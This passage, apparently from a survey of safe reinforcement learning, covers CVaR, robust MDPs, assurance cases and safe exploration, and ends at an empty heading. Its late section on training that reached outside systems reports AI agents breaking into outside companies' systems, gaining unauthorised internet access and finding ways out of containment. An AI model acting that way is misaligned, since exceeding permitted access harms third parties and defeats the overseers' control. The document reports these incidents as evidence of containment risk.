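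One test of return capping used a simulated maze where each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal gains 16. The short route passes a guard post. A guard is there in 20 per cent of runs and imposes a random penalty that averages 32. The short route is better on average, but the worst 5 per cent of its runs average about −54. On the longer route, which avoids the guard, about 95 per cent of runs score −3.7 or better. With α = 0.05, return capping found the longer route in all six training attempts. A version of PPO trained only on the worst episodes found it in two, settled on the short route in one and failed to reach the goal in three. The 2014 method never reached the goal, and in a betting game with favourable odds it learned to bet nothing.

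Return capping has a setting for the minimum ceiling. In the maze, the program settled on the short route when this minimum was set to the theoretically correct value, and a lower value worked better. The tests were small simulations, so they show that the method learns from fewer episodes, but not that it would find a one-in-a-million failure.

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin, Brunskill and colleagues, 2019) offers another way to learn from less data. Its algorithm applies the principle of optimism under uncertainty by shifting probability from the lowest predicted returns to the highest. This leads it to try unfamiliar actions, so it should find a cautious policy sooner, but it may take more risks while learning.

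The best action for CVaR can depend on what has already happened in the episode, so Mead and colleagues add the total reward so far to the state, much as *Saute RL* adds the remaining budget. A common shortcut picks the action with the best CVaR at each step. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples in which this shortcut achieves neither the best CVaR for the whole episode nor the best CVaR under a step-by-step definition.

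### Planning against the worst model

A *robust MDP* replaces the single table of transition probabilities $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of tables that might be true. The goal is the policy whose return is highest under the worst table in the set:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P)$$

The idea of a robust MDP dates from the 1970s. Garud Iyengar published the modern theory in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui in a separate paper. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also assumes the worst disturbance, but it is used to avoid harm, whereas a robust MDP is usually used to get a good return.

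Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out how to solve the problem. In its simplest form, the robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

Here $v(s)$ is the return that the best policy can guarantee from state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ contains the possible probabilities of each next state $s'$ after action $a$. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with estimated probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an expected value of 8.2. If up to 0.1 of the probability may be assigned to the wrong states, the worst case moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, and the value falls to 7.2. The program does this for every action, picks the highest value and repeats the calculation for all states until the values settle. Each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at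 most γ.

The equation gives the right answer if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst probabilities for one state-action pair do not restrict those for any other pair. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, credit this result to the 2005 papers. Later work extended it to sets that are independent only from state to state. For these sets, the best policy may have to randomise.

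Real uncertainty is often not rectangular, because errors in different states are linked. A wet road weakens a car's brakes everywhere at once, but a rectangular set also allows for a road that is wet exactly where the car most needs to brake. A policy built on that set is protected in both cases but is more cautious. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets that account for these links. Grand-Clément shows that for general non-rectangular sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

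One of his examples shows how much memory can help a policy when errors are linked over time. One of two actions always leads to a rewarding state and the other never does, but which is which is unknown at the start. Without memory, a policy can do no better than choose at random each time, while a policy with memory can find the right action in one trial and then repeat it. With a discount factor of 0.9, his formulas give a guaranteed return of about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it.

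For systems too large for these calculations, developers often train an adversary. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes how a second learning program controls features of the simulated environment and is trained to minimise the first program's reward. The designer trains the two in turn and has to keep their abilities balanced. The resulting policy has withstood one adversary, which may not have found the worst case.

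### How a larger set makes a policy timid

Suppose a crash on either delivery route does 50 units of damage, and the vehicle can also stay in its depot and earn nothing. At the estimated crash rates, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5 per trip and the slow route 5.5. The table shows the worst-case value of each choice if the true rates may be several times the estimates.

| Largest true rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Fast | Slow | Depot |
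|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 13 | −22.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The robust policy switches from the fast route to the slow one at a multiple of 2 and stops driving at 12. If the estimates were right, taking the slow route wastes 2 units per trip and staying at the depot wastes 7.5. García and Fernández report that an early algorithm that considered only the worst outcome of each action was extremely pessimistic in a simulated cliff walk.

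### Why caution about luck resembles caution about models

CVaR is itself a worst case over a set of probabilities. Grand-Clément gives the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{P'} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P'}[R] \;:\; P'(\omega) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}P(\omega) \text{ for every outcome } \omega\Big\}$$

With α = 0.05, an imaginary opponent can make any outcome up to 20 times as likely. For policy B, it raises the chance of disaster from 0.01 to 0.2, so the average cost becomes 20, which equals the policy's CVaR. A policy with a low CVaR therefore also has some protection against a model that understates rare dangers.

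The match is less convenient over many steps. CVaR for a whole episode limits the opponent to a factor of 20 in total, so what it does at one step restricts what it can do later. This makes the set non-rectangular and the problem hard to solve. Applying CVaR again at each step makes the set rectangular and the calculation easy, but the opponent can then use its factor of 20 every time, reaching 400 after two steps. The per-step score can also depend on when rewards arrive, not just on their total. Mead and colleagues chose the whole-episode version because its risk level is easier to interpret.

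More data also reduces the need for caution about a wrong model, but not about rare losses, because it doesn't make them less frequent. A million recorded episodes would show whether policy B's disasters happen in 1 per cent of cases or 3, and would shrink the uncertainty set.

### Training across many simulators

Robotics developers often use a simpler method, *domain randomisation*. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes it as drawing quantities such as friction, mass and sensor noise at random during training, so that the policy has to work across the range of values. It is a natural way to address the losses Kwon and colleagues found when they moved policies from one simulated patient to others.

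The usual goal is still an average. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) warns that optimizing an average may be unacceptable where a system has to perform well in conditions that count for little in that average. If a simulator draws a car's braking strength evenly between 4 and 6 m/s², a policy that crashes only below 4.02 fails in 1 per cent of training runs. Optimizing the average does little to correct this, for the same reason that comparing averages doesn't distinguish policy B from policy A.

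Randomisation also covers only the variation that someone thought to include. Varying the brakes in simulation does not prepare a car for a radar that overstates every gap by 4 metres. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) says the method relies on the hope that a policy that does well in every simulated version will also do well in the real world. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) analyses when that hope is justified and stresses the value of memory, because a policy can use recent events to work out which version it is in.

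Adding more variation also has drawbacks. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) found that sampling settings uniformly could produce poor and inconsistent policies. Training more often on the settings where behaviour differed most from that in a reference simulator gave more consistent results, both in simulation and on real robots. *Continual Domain Randomization* (2024) introduces the variations a few at a time. In reaching and grasping tasks on a real robot, this matched or beat randomising everything at once.

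### Choosing the risk level or the set

All these methods need someone to decide how cautious to be, and critics object that this is as hard as choosing a penalty weight. Mead and colleagues answer that a CVaR level is easier to interpret than the strength of an adversary or a change to the reward. For example, a doctor can understand a level that covers the worst one day in twenty.

The effects of that choice are harder to foresee. With α = 0.05, policy B has a CVaR cost of 20, so the program would prefer a policy that always costs 19, although its average cost is 19 times as high. In general, when costs are never negative, the program may accept an average cost up to 1/α times as high to avoid rare losses. As with a penalty weight, the doctor is still trading off results on ordinary days against results on bad ones.

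Uncertainty sets are better in this respect because data can determine their size. If a set contains the true model with a given probability, the robust policy's true return is at least its calculated worst case with at least that probability, a result set as an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes. A set built to contain the true model with 95 per cent confidence therefore gives a guarantee much like that of Thomas and colleagues with δ = 0.05.

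Suppose the operator has recorded 100 crashes in 10,000 trips on the slow route and 5 in 100 on the fast one. With 95 per cent joint confidence, standard limits put the crash rates at no more than about 0.012 and 0.113. The worst-case values are then 5.4 for the slow route and 4.4 for the fast one, so the vehicle takes the slow route. If the operator had seen 50 crashes in 1,000 fast trips, the upper limit would be about 0.065 and the fast route's worst-case value would be 6.7, so the vehicle would take the fast route. The policy accepts more risk as evidence accumulates, without anyone having to choose a weight.

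The size often doesn't need to be exact. In the route example, every multiple between 2 and 12 leads to the slow route, whereas no penalty weight selected the doctor's middle insulin setting. A designer can compute the policy for a range of sizes and check whether it changes across the plausible ones.

The objection is strongest when conditions may change, because confidence limits computed from summer trips don't account for ice. Someone has to anticipate ice, decide how far to widen the set, and accept that the vehicle may then stay in its depot on days when it could have driven safely.

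## Safe as a property of the whole system, shown by an assurance case

Safety engineers judge the whole product. They argue that no theorem about a learning algorithm can make the product safe, because many accidents start outside the algorithm. Safety engineers routinely anticipate hazards such as ice, which no learning algorithm does.

The insulin calculator can recommend a dangerous dose even when its policy's settings are correct. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL, the target is 108 and a CF of 12 is exactly right for this patient. The correct dose is 1 unit. If a worn sensor reads 180, the calculator recommends 6 units. The five extra units lower glucose by a further 60 mg/dL, to 48, which is severe hypoglycaemia. The settings may have passed a test at 95 per cent confidence on records from a working sensor. The remedies, such as a replacement date for the sensor or a second reading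 before any large dose, lie outside the learning program.

### Finding the hazards

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and an accident as the harm that results from failing to control a hazard well enough. For example, high-pressure gas in a canister is a hazard, and a violent rupture is an accident. A stronger canister or a release valve lowers the risk. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and the ways they could lead to accidents.

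Traditional hazard analysis examines a system part by part, but a policy stored in one neural network has no parts with separate functions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and works out who or what controls each part of the operation. For each control action, the analyst then asks what happens if the controller omits it, takes it when it isn't needed, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late.

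Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They could not break the network into parts, so they divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and reported tests of obstacle avoidance. The drone got past a tree on every flight in still air and in a light breeze. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55 per cent at 9 m/s and 40 per cent at 18 m/s. With three trees instead of one, the success rate was 90 per cent even without wind. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training.

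An operator can enforce such a limit with a wind gauge and a rule, without retraining the policy. But the evidence for this limit is weak. With 19 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could still be 20 per cent. Even in still air, the drone flew closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 metres, which the researchers had listed as a hazard. They retrained the drone with wind and a stronger penalty for flying too close, but they do not report whether it did better.

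### From hazards to an argument

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "this calculator is acceptably safe for adults with type 1 diabetes at home". Its writers divide the claim into narrower ones until each is supported directly by evidence, such as a test, a proof or an inspection. They also state their assumptions so reviewers can challenge them. Many industries draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format where boxes hold the claims and diamonds mark those that still need support.

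Bragg and Habli sketched a safety argument for reinforcement learning. A conventional assurance case relies on predictions of how the software will behave, but a program that keeps learning may change its decisions. Their main claims are therefore that the system is now in a safe configuration and that each change in its behaviour leads to another safe one. If the system can't make such a change, it must be able to move safely into a restricted fail-safe state. They left the evidence for these claims to later work.

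Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez think much depends on how the designer sets rewards and costs. Overly protective costs remove most of the benefit of learning, while overly liberal ones increase the risk. Restricting what the program can learn may also prevent it from finding the safest action. Failing safe takes care too, because a car that detects a fault may need to keep control until it has slowed enough for a human driver to take over. They consider a means of human intervention mandatory in every real-world application, but do not think it makes a system safe by itself.

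Habli and other York researchers later published AMLAS, a full procedure for assuring learned components, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. The procedure produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

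### AMLAS-RL on a delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must deliver goods within 250 time steps, before its energy runs out. Its route contains an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods, all in random positions. Each of the procedure's six stages ends with a written argument that connects its evidence to the safety claims.

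The scoping stage takes descriptions of the vehicle, its surroundings and the hazards, and produces safety requirements for the learned component. The team in the example used a hazard and operability study, in which people ask what would happen if each function deviated from its purpose. They found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk, and that a crash endangers the staff who recover the vehicle, which is easy to miss when looking only at the vehicle. The vehicle must therefore reach its goal with probability at least 0.6, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with probability at most 0.1. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving such limits from an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. A case can therefore include a comparison with current practice or a fixed limit on harm.

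Next, the team translates these requirements into terms that a developer can test. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a camera that detects pedestrians, where the box drawn around a person may be at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension. Requirements for a policy that controls the whole vehicle need little translation, because the policy's behaviour is the vehicle's behaviour. The team still flags collisions and time in unsafe zones as harms that may conflict with reaching the goal, so that developers can treat them as costs.

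The third stage is data management. In supervised learning, this stage produces data sets, but a reinforcement learning program generates its own data as it acts, so AMLAS-RL asks for a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it. AMLAS-RL also requires evidence that any simulator is accurate and covers the conditions of use. Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator models the vehicle perfectly, but developers of a real vehicle would have to prove this.

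The developers then train the policy and keep a log of their design choices, including the reward. In the example, they trained it for 500 episodes, with a reward for getting closer to the goal and fixed penalties for unsafe zones and collisions. They tested it in 1,000 random trials and passed it to the verification team, which ran 500 random trials of its own and 250 that started close to the obstacle. The team also built a simplified Markov model from 5,000 more trials and calculated the same quantities with model-checking software.

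| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones: at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions: at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. The example therefore never reached deployment, the last stage, where the team would test the whole delivery and log any sequence of faulty behaviour. They would check, for example, whether the vehicle had learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which might earn full reward in the simulator but endanger the goods. If the vehicle crashed or entered unsafe zones, the team might add a shield.

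The procedure exposed a weakness that the random trials had missed, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The observed rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials has a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of about 57.7 per cent, so the tests don't establish that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. Establishing that would take about 40,000 trials if the observed rate stayed near 60.4 per cent. The collision result is stronger, with an upper bound of about 9 per cent in the developers' tests. The requirement for unsafe zones sets a limit for each mission, but the table reports only averages, and many missions could have exceeded 20 steps even with an average of 16.

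The paper also contains two mistakes in its formulas. The reward function subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for colliding. The model-checking formulas swap the labels for goal and collision, so they would require a crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. The test results suggest these are only printing errors. In a real project, an independent reviewer would need to catch them, because a policy trained on the printed reward function could learn to crash.

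Experience with physical machines is limited. Imrie and colleagues cite a 2024 safety case for the learned component of a small self-driving car, but its developers applied only three of the AMLAS stages, after the component was built.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Most safety requirements are far stricter than a 60 per cent success rate, and testing alone can rarely establish them. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

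$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This rule gave the bound of 1.5 per cent for the 200 failure-free runs of the quasi-Seldonian insulin program.

For a machine in continuous use, the evidence is counted in hours rather than trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours, a developer needs about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That would take a single machine 342 years, or a fleet of 1,000 machines 125 days. If one failure occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

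The hours must also come from the version in use. If a developer updates the policy every month, the fleet collects only 730,000 hours on each version, enough to support a claim of at most about four failures per million hours. To count hours from an earlier version, the developer must argue that the update changed nothing relevant to safety. Simulated hours are easy to collect, but three million hours with a perfect simulated sensor provide no evidence about sensor faults.

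Engineers therefore combine testing with other evidence, such as independent protection. Suppose an alarm stops 99 in 100 dangerous insulin doses. The calculator is then allowed one dangerous dose every 10,000 hours instead of one every million, and 30,000 hours without one are enough to show that it meets this limit. This calculation holds only if the alarm and the calculator fail independently. If they use the same sensor, both can fail at once. Hawkins and colleagues also allow backup components to reduce what must be shown about the learned component, and warn that human supervisors may trust a machine too readily.

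### What regulators require

A regulator that approves a learning system has to decide what may change afterwards. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. Under Article 9, they must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no number, and says that measures for robustness can include backup or fail-safe plans. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

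The EU AI Act allows systems to keep learning after sale. Article 15 requires their developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs. An insulin calculator could create such a loop by avoiding a dose and so never collecting the data that would show it was safe. Under Article 43, a provider can specify future changes at the first conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale, and then make them without another assessment. A statistical guarantee can count as evidence, but no stated confidence level is automatically enough.

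The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, except for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The regulation also moves machinery, including factory robots, to its own law, for which the Commission must write matching requirements by August 2028. A program used only to improve performance doesn't normally count as a safety component, but it does if its failure would endanger health. For example, a controller used only to save fuel would count if a fault in it could cause a crash.

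In the United States, a 2022 law lets medical device makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* for approval along with the device. The Food and Drug Administration asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, those changes don't need a new application. This is also a form of bounded change. A plan for the insulin calculator could allow new CR values between 8.5 and 11 if each update passes a stated test. The release test of Thomas and colleagues could serve as that test, but the plan would also need to limit the total chance of error over many updates.

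The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), EASA's first usable guidance on machine learning is for systems that assist a human, and it covers only models that developers train before approval and then freeze. A policy that keeps learning in flight is therefore outside the guidance, even with a guarantee that it will learn safely.

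### Guarantees and the assumptions behind them

Algorithm designers object that an assurance case can be thorough about everything except the learned policy. The AMLAS-RL example supports this objection, since its developers accepted 60.2 per cent as meeting a 60 per cent requirement without calculating a confidence bound. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee and may miss rare failures. A persuasive assurance case could even make reviewers more confident without making the product safer.

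Safety engineers reply that the designers' guarantees also have gaps. Imrie and colleagues say that safe reinforcement learning methods fall short of systematic assurance across a system's development and use. The proof for the braking filter assumes, but cannot establish, that the car can slow by 5 m/s every second. In an assurance case, the braking figure becomes a claim that needs evidence, such as tests on wet roads, a maintenance schedule for the brakes and a monitor that compares actual braking with the assumed figure.

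Both sides' criticisms are correct, and the two kinds of evidence complement each other. A confidence bound at the verification stage would have shown the AMLAS-RL team that it needed more trials or a better policy. The team would then have to justify, in the assurance case, treating those trials as representative of real deliveries. But an assurance case can only cover assumptions that someone has identified. Engineers using AMLAS assume that the safety requirements for the learned component are correct and leave their justification to the safety case for the wider system. If the engineers who write that wider case forget about ice, the verification team will have no requirement that prompts it to test for ice.

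## Whether a system may learn by trial in the real world

An assurance case is easier to write for a policy that no longer changes. Under EASA's guidance, developers must freeze a model before it can be approved, and more cautious researchers would apply that rule beyond aviation. They hold that a system should learn in a simulator or from recorded data, where its mistakes hurt nobody, and should be deployed only after it has finished learning. Other researchers, including a group at ETH Zurich, hold that a system can also learn safely in the real world if it starts with enough knowledge of its surroundings.

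Vignola and colleagues, who belong to that group, accept that reinforcement learning is now largely confined to tasks with accurate simulations or good demonstrations. But they point out that nobody fully knows how a physical system will respond, so every action is partly an experiment. Freezing the policy doesn't remove this uncertainty. The diabetes policies that Kwon and colleagues tested had finished learning, yet most exceeded their risk limit on new patients. A frozen policy also can't use what it observes to correct itself.

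### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

Suppose a robot operates a machine with one unlabelled switch, which doubles the machine's output in world A and destroys the machine in world B. The robot observes the same things in both worlds until it presses the switch, so the probability *p* that it ever presses it must also be the same. If safety requires the probability of destroying the machine to be at most δ, then *p* must be at most δ, and the robot misses the improvement in world A with probability at least 1 − δ. When δ = 0.05, it misses the improvement at least 95 per cent of the time.

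Better statistics can't help, because the robot learns nothing about this switch from a million trials of the other controls unless something connects them to it. Vignola and colleagues therefore call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", meaning the problem has no solution as stated. The robot needs a way to tell the two worlds apart before it presses the switch. It could use a manual, a simulator, or the knowledge that danger builds up gradually, so that a slight turn of a dial gives a slight warning. The robot also needs at least one behavior already known to be safe.

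### Always being able to return

Much of the theory of exploration assumes *ergodicity*, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) noted that most physical systems are not ergodic. They proposed that an agent should explore only in ways that always leave it a policy for returning to where it started, with at least a probability of success that the user chooses. Because the agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities, it averages over its beliefs about them.

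Suppose a rover may drive down into a crater only if its chance of getting back is at least 0.95. It estimates that the soil is firm with probability 0.8. It can climb out of firm soil with probability 0.99 and out of loose soil with probability 0.3. Its chance of returning is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.85, so it may not go down. It may drive along the rim and examine the soil there. If this raises its estimate for firm soil to 0.96, its chance of returning rises to about 0.96 and it may go down. The rule makes the rover gather information through reversible actions before it takes one that may be irreversible.

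Requiring a system to be able to return is different from requiring it to stay in the recoverable set, which a safety filter enforces. A filter against collisions would let a rover drive into a crater it cannot leave, because getting stuck does not damage the rover. The return rule would allow a robot to knock someone over if it could then roll back to its starting point, so designers still need a separate limit on harm. The rule can also be too strict, since it would forbid a spacecraft to land if it could not take off again.

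### Enlarging a known safe set

Gaussian-process methods start from settings that are known to be safe and use the model's estimate of its own uncertainty to decide which others to add. In SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, an untested setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is a lower confidence bound on a measure of safety at $x$, $h$ is the lowest acceptable value of that measure, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the measure can change.

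Suppose a car is learning how fast it can take a bend, and its clearance from the edge of the road must stay above zero. Engineers know that the clearance shrinks by at most 0.4 metres for each extra metre per second. After several runs at 10 m/s, the program estimates the clearance at 1.2 metres, give or take 0.2, so the lower bound is 1.0. Driving 1.0/0.4 = 2.5 m/s faster would reduce the clearance by at most 1.0 metre, so any speed below 12.5 m/s becomes safe to try.

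At 12.5 m/s, the lower bound is 0.8 metres, which extends the safe set to 14.5 m/s. A bound of 0.35 metres at 14.5 m/s extends it to about 15.4 m/s. The increases shrink as the car approaches its true limit. From the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the set, SafeOpt picks the one whose result is most uncertain, which isn't always the highest speed allowed.

The method's safety depends on $L$. If the tyres begin to slip at 11 m/s and the clearance then falls by 1.5 metres for each extra metre per second, the car leaves the road on its first run at 12.5 m/s. The method can also miss good settings. A motor may vibrate dangerously between 20 and 30 revolutions per second but run smoothly at 40, and a program that starts at 10 will never reach 40.

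In SafeOpt, each trial is a single choice of settings. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to an agent that moves between states, and combined it with the return rule. The agent adds a new state to the safe set only if the confidence bound permits it and the agent can get there and back through states already known to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) modelled the machine's motion with a Gaussian process, and enlarged the set of states from which a controller provably brings the machine back to rest.

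Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* and report that SafeOpt-style optimisation has worked on real systems, though only with a few adjustable settings. The 2017 method divides the state space into a grid and needs someone to reset the machine at every time step. Methods for finite sets of states, including Moldovan and Abbeel's, need too much computation when a problem has many variables.

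### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues replace the known safe set with a known safe policy. It may perform poorly, and it can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act in the real world but hands control to the cautious one when the cost budget $d$ is at risk. The new policy may take its proposed action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

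where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking this action and following the cautious policy from then on. The forecast includes a penalty for every step at which the program's learned model is uncertain.

Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10, and costs are not discounted. The model predicts a further cost of 8, and the uncertainty penalty is 9. The total of 27 exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the penalty for the same action might fall to 4, which would bring the total to 22, and the new policy could go ahead.

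Between real episodes, the new policy practises inside the learned model. A practice episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives the reward that the cautious policy can be relied on to earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can earn more within the budget. A bonus for visiting poorly understood states helps it collect the data that shrink the penalty.

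Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the average shortfall in reward relative to the best safe policy tends to zero. One δ covers all of training, whereas each repeat of the release test of Thomas and colleagues adds to the total chance of error. But the user must supply more knowledge, because the proof assumes Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the machine's response can vary, and a cautious policy that stays within the budget under every model consistent with the initial knowledge.

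Vignola and colleagues make similar assumptions but treat uncertainty differently. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ random models that fit the prior knowledge and adjusts them as data arrive. It accepts a policy only if the policy stays within a slightly tightened budget in all of them. The proof needs at least one of the models to be close to the truth. If a random model is close with probability $q$, then

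$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

models are enough, which is 299 for δ = 0.05 and $q$ = 0.01. But $q$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If it is 0.1 for one variable, it is one in a million for six, and $M$ rises to about three million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and say that far fewer models work in practice. A developer who uses fewer has test results to rely on, but not the proof.

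SBSRL also requires each episode to yield a minimum amount of new information. When no safe policy can provide that much, the program stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy it can find. That policy is nearly optimal only among those the program can reach through a continuous series of safe policies, so the problem of the vibrating motor remains.

### How the two methods performed

To test SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies in simulators with altered physics, then continued the learning under the true physics. SOOPER's highest average safety cost at any point in training stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and its reward matched or beat that of every rival that also stayed within the limit. It also met the limit when swinging up a pole using only small greyscale images, and when its cautious policy was learned from two million recorded steps of a Safety Gym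 task. Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on two simulated swing-up tasks and found no violations in five training runs. A version that checked policies only against the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

Both groups then trained a small remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind tyres. Wendl and colleagues started with a policy from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car's average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and its final reward was about twice that of the original policy. Vignola and colleagues started with recordings of real drives. In three training runs, the car improved on the original policy and stayed within its cost limit, while the version that used the average model had higher costs during training.

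These results show that learning in place can work on a real machine when the prior knowledge is good, but they are a long way from showing that it is safe around people. The two papers share several authors, so neither is an independent check on the other. The guarantees apply to whole training runs, and five runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent, or 63 per cent for three runs. In both papers, the limit is on average cost, which Vignola and colleagues measured as the energy the car lost in collisions, so a light bump could fall within the limit.

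The practical versions of both algorithms also estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and the proofs don't establish that this estimate is reliable. Both methods assume that each episode ends with a reset, as when someone carries the car back to its starting place, but a patient can't be reset this way.

### Training that reached outside systems

The cautious view assumes that nothing the learner does inside a simulator can affect anyone outside it. This is true of a simulated car but less certain for language-model agents, which are programs that use models like those behind chatbots to carry out tasks by running code and using other software. These agents practise on computers that are often in the same data centres as other systems.

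In July 2026, during an evaluation rather than training, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test environment was not supposed to give the agents direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) said the unreleased model involved was a research prototype, which it had since deactivated. In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that staff had paused access to another model after it failed in new ways during internal use, and had later partly restored access.

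In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. At the time of the announcement, its largest planned training run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which a model used tools.

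In the clearest case, a research model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, dates this to 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents still found ways out, which the company says it then closed.

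According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, whether in training or elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

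One training incident with limited access is enough to refute the claim that training in a closed environment is harmless by definition, although it is not much data and most of the details come from the company itself. A developer has to show that the environment is closed, and show it again as the model improves. More data normally enlarge the safe set in SafeOpt, but learning can shrink it for a language-model agent, because an environment that contained the agent last month may no longer contain it.

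### A safety case for a training run

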